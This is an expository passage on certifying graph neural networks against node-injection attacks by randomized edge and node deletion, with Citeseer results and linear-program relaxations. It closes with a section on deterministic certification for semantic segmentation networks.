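In a graph injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes with any attributes and links them to existing ones. The new links enlarge receptive fields, so the certificate for attribute changes doesn't apply. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) solves this with noise that deletes each link with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$. An injected node can affect a label only if some path between them survives the deletions.

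The certificate covers the worst case, in which a single message from any injected node changes the label. A path of $i$ links survives with probability $((1-p_e)(1-p_n))^i$, and one minus the product of the probabilities that each path breaks is an upper bound on the probability that any message arrives. A node's label is safe if this bound is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the node's two most likely labels. The attacker tries to place the new links so that as many labels as possible fail this test.

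In their tests on Citeseer, each injected node could have at most four links, and the certificate covered 100 randomly chosen nodes that the model had classified correctly. With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, Lai and colleagues report these certified shares:

| Injected nodes | Each node alone | First linear program | Second linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
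| 100 | 0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

A rough calculation explains the last row. A direct link delivers its message with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so a label that never changes under the noise can withstand 34 direct links before the chance of receiving at least one message reaches one half. All 140 injected nodes can link to the same target, so no target is safe when considered on its own. But the nodes have only 560 links in total, enough to defeat about 16 targets, which leaves about 84 of the 100 safe.

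The two linear programs differ in how they treat messages that pass through a second injected node. Such a message needs two of the attacker's links, so the exact problem contains products of unknowns. Both programs replace these products with McCormick constraints. The first program has a separate variable for every product, about 2 million for 140 injected nodes and 100 targets. The second adds up each injected node's links to other injected nodes before multiplying, so it needs only 14,000 products. The second program takes about a minute and gives tighter bounds.

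At 20 injected nodes, both linear programs certify fewer labels than the older method that tests each node alone. The attacker can add at most 20 direct links to any target, which is too few to flip a stable label. The linear programs divide the 80 available links among many targets and count fractions of flips that add up to three. The additive guarantee from the three-label example doesn't apply because, besides the total budget, the attacker is limited to one link from each injected node to each target. Lai and colleagues point out that a verifier can run both kinds of certificate on the same samples and combine them. They could solve the exact integer problem only for up to 12 injected nodes, where the relaxation lowered the certified share by about five percentage points.

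These tests use extreme noise that removes 90% of the links and 80% of the nodes. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which the smoothed model was less accurate than a classifier that ignores the links, but matching such a classifier is a low standard for a graph network.

### Segmentation without sampling

Deterministic verifiers have no failure probability. Reachability methods follow the set of allowed images through the network, layer by layer, and compute a set that contains every possible output. A pixel passes if its label has the best score everywhere in that set. According to Fischer and colleagues, Tran and colleagues extended deterministic certification to semantic segmentation in 2021, but only for small networks.

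If linear bound propagation used one backward pass for each rival label at each pixel, it would need about 38 million passes for a Cityscapes image with 19 possible classes. SegCertify ran the network 110 times per image to get its results at a radius of 0.17.

Deterministic bounds can still be used in a collective certificate, as the convex relaxations were on Citeseer. For a segmentation network whose pixels have small receptive fields, the verifier would compute the smallest uncertified change for each pixel, then solve the same linear program over the attacker's budget. Estimating the ranges of hidden neurons from samples, as Marzari and colleagues do, would tighten the bounds, but the certificate would again hold only with a stated probability, and the verifier would have to correct for the number of pixels.
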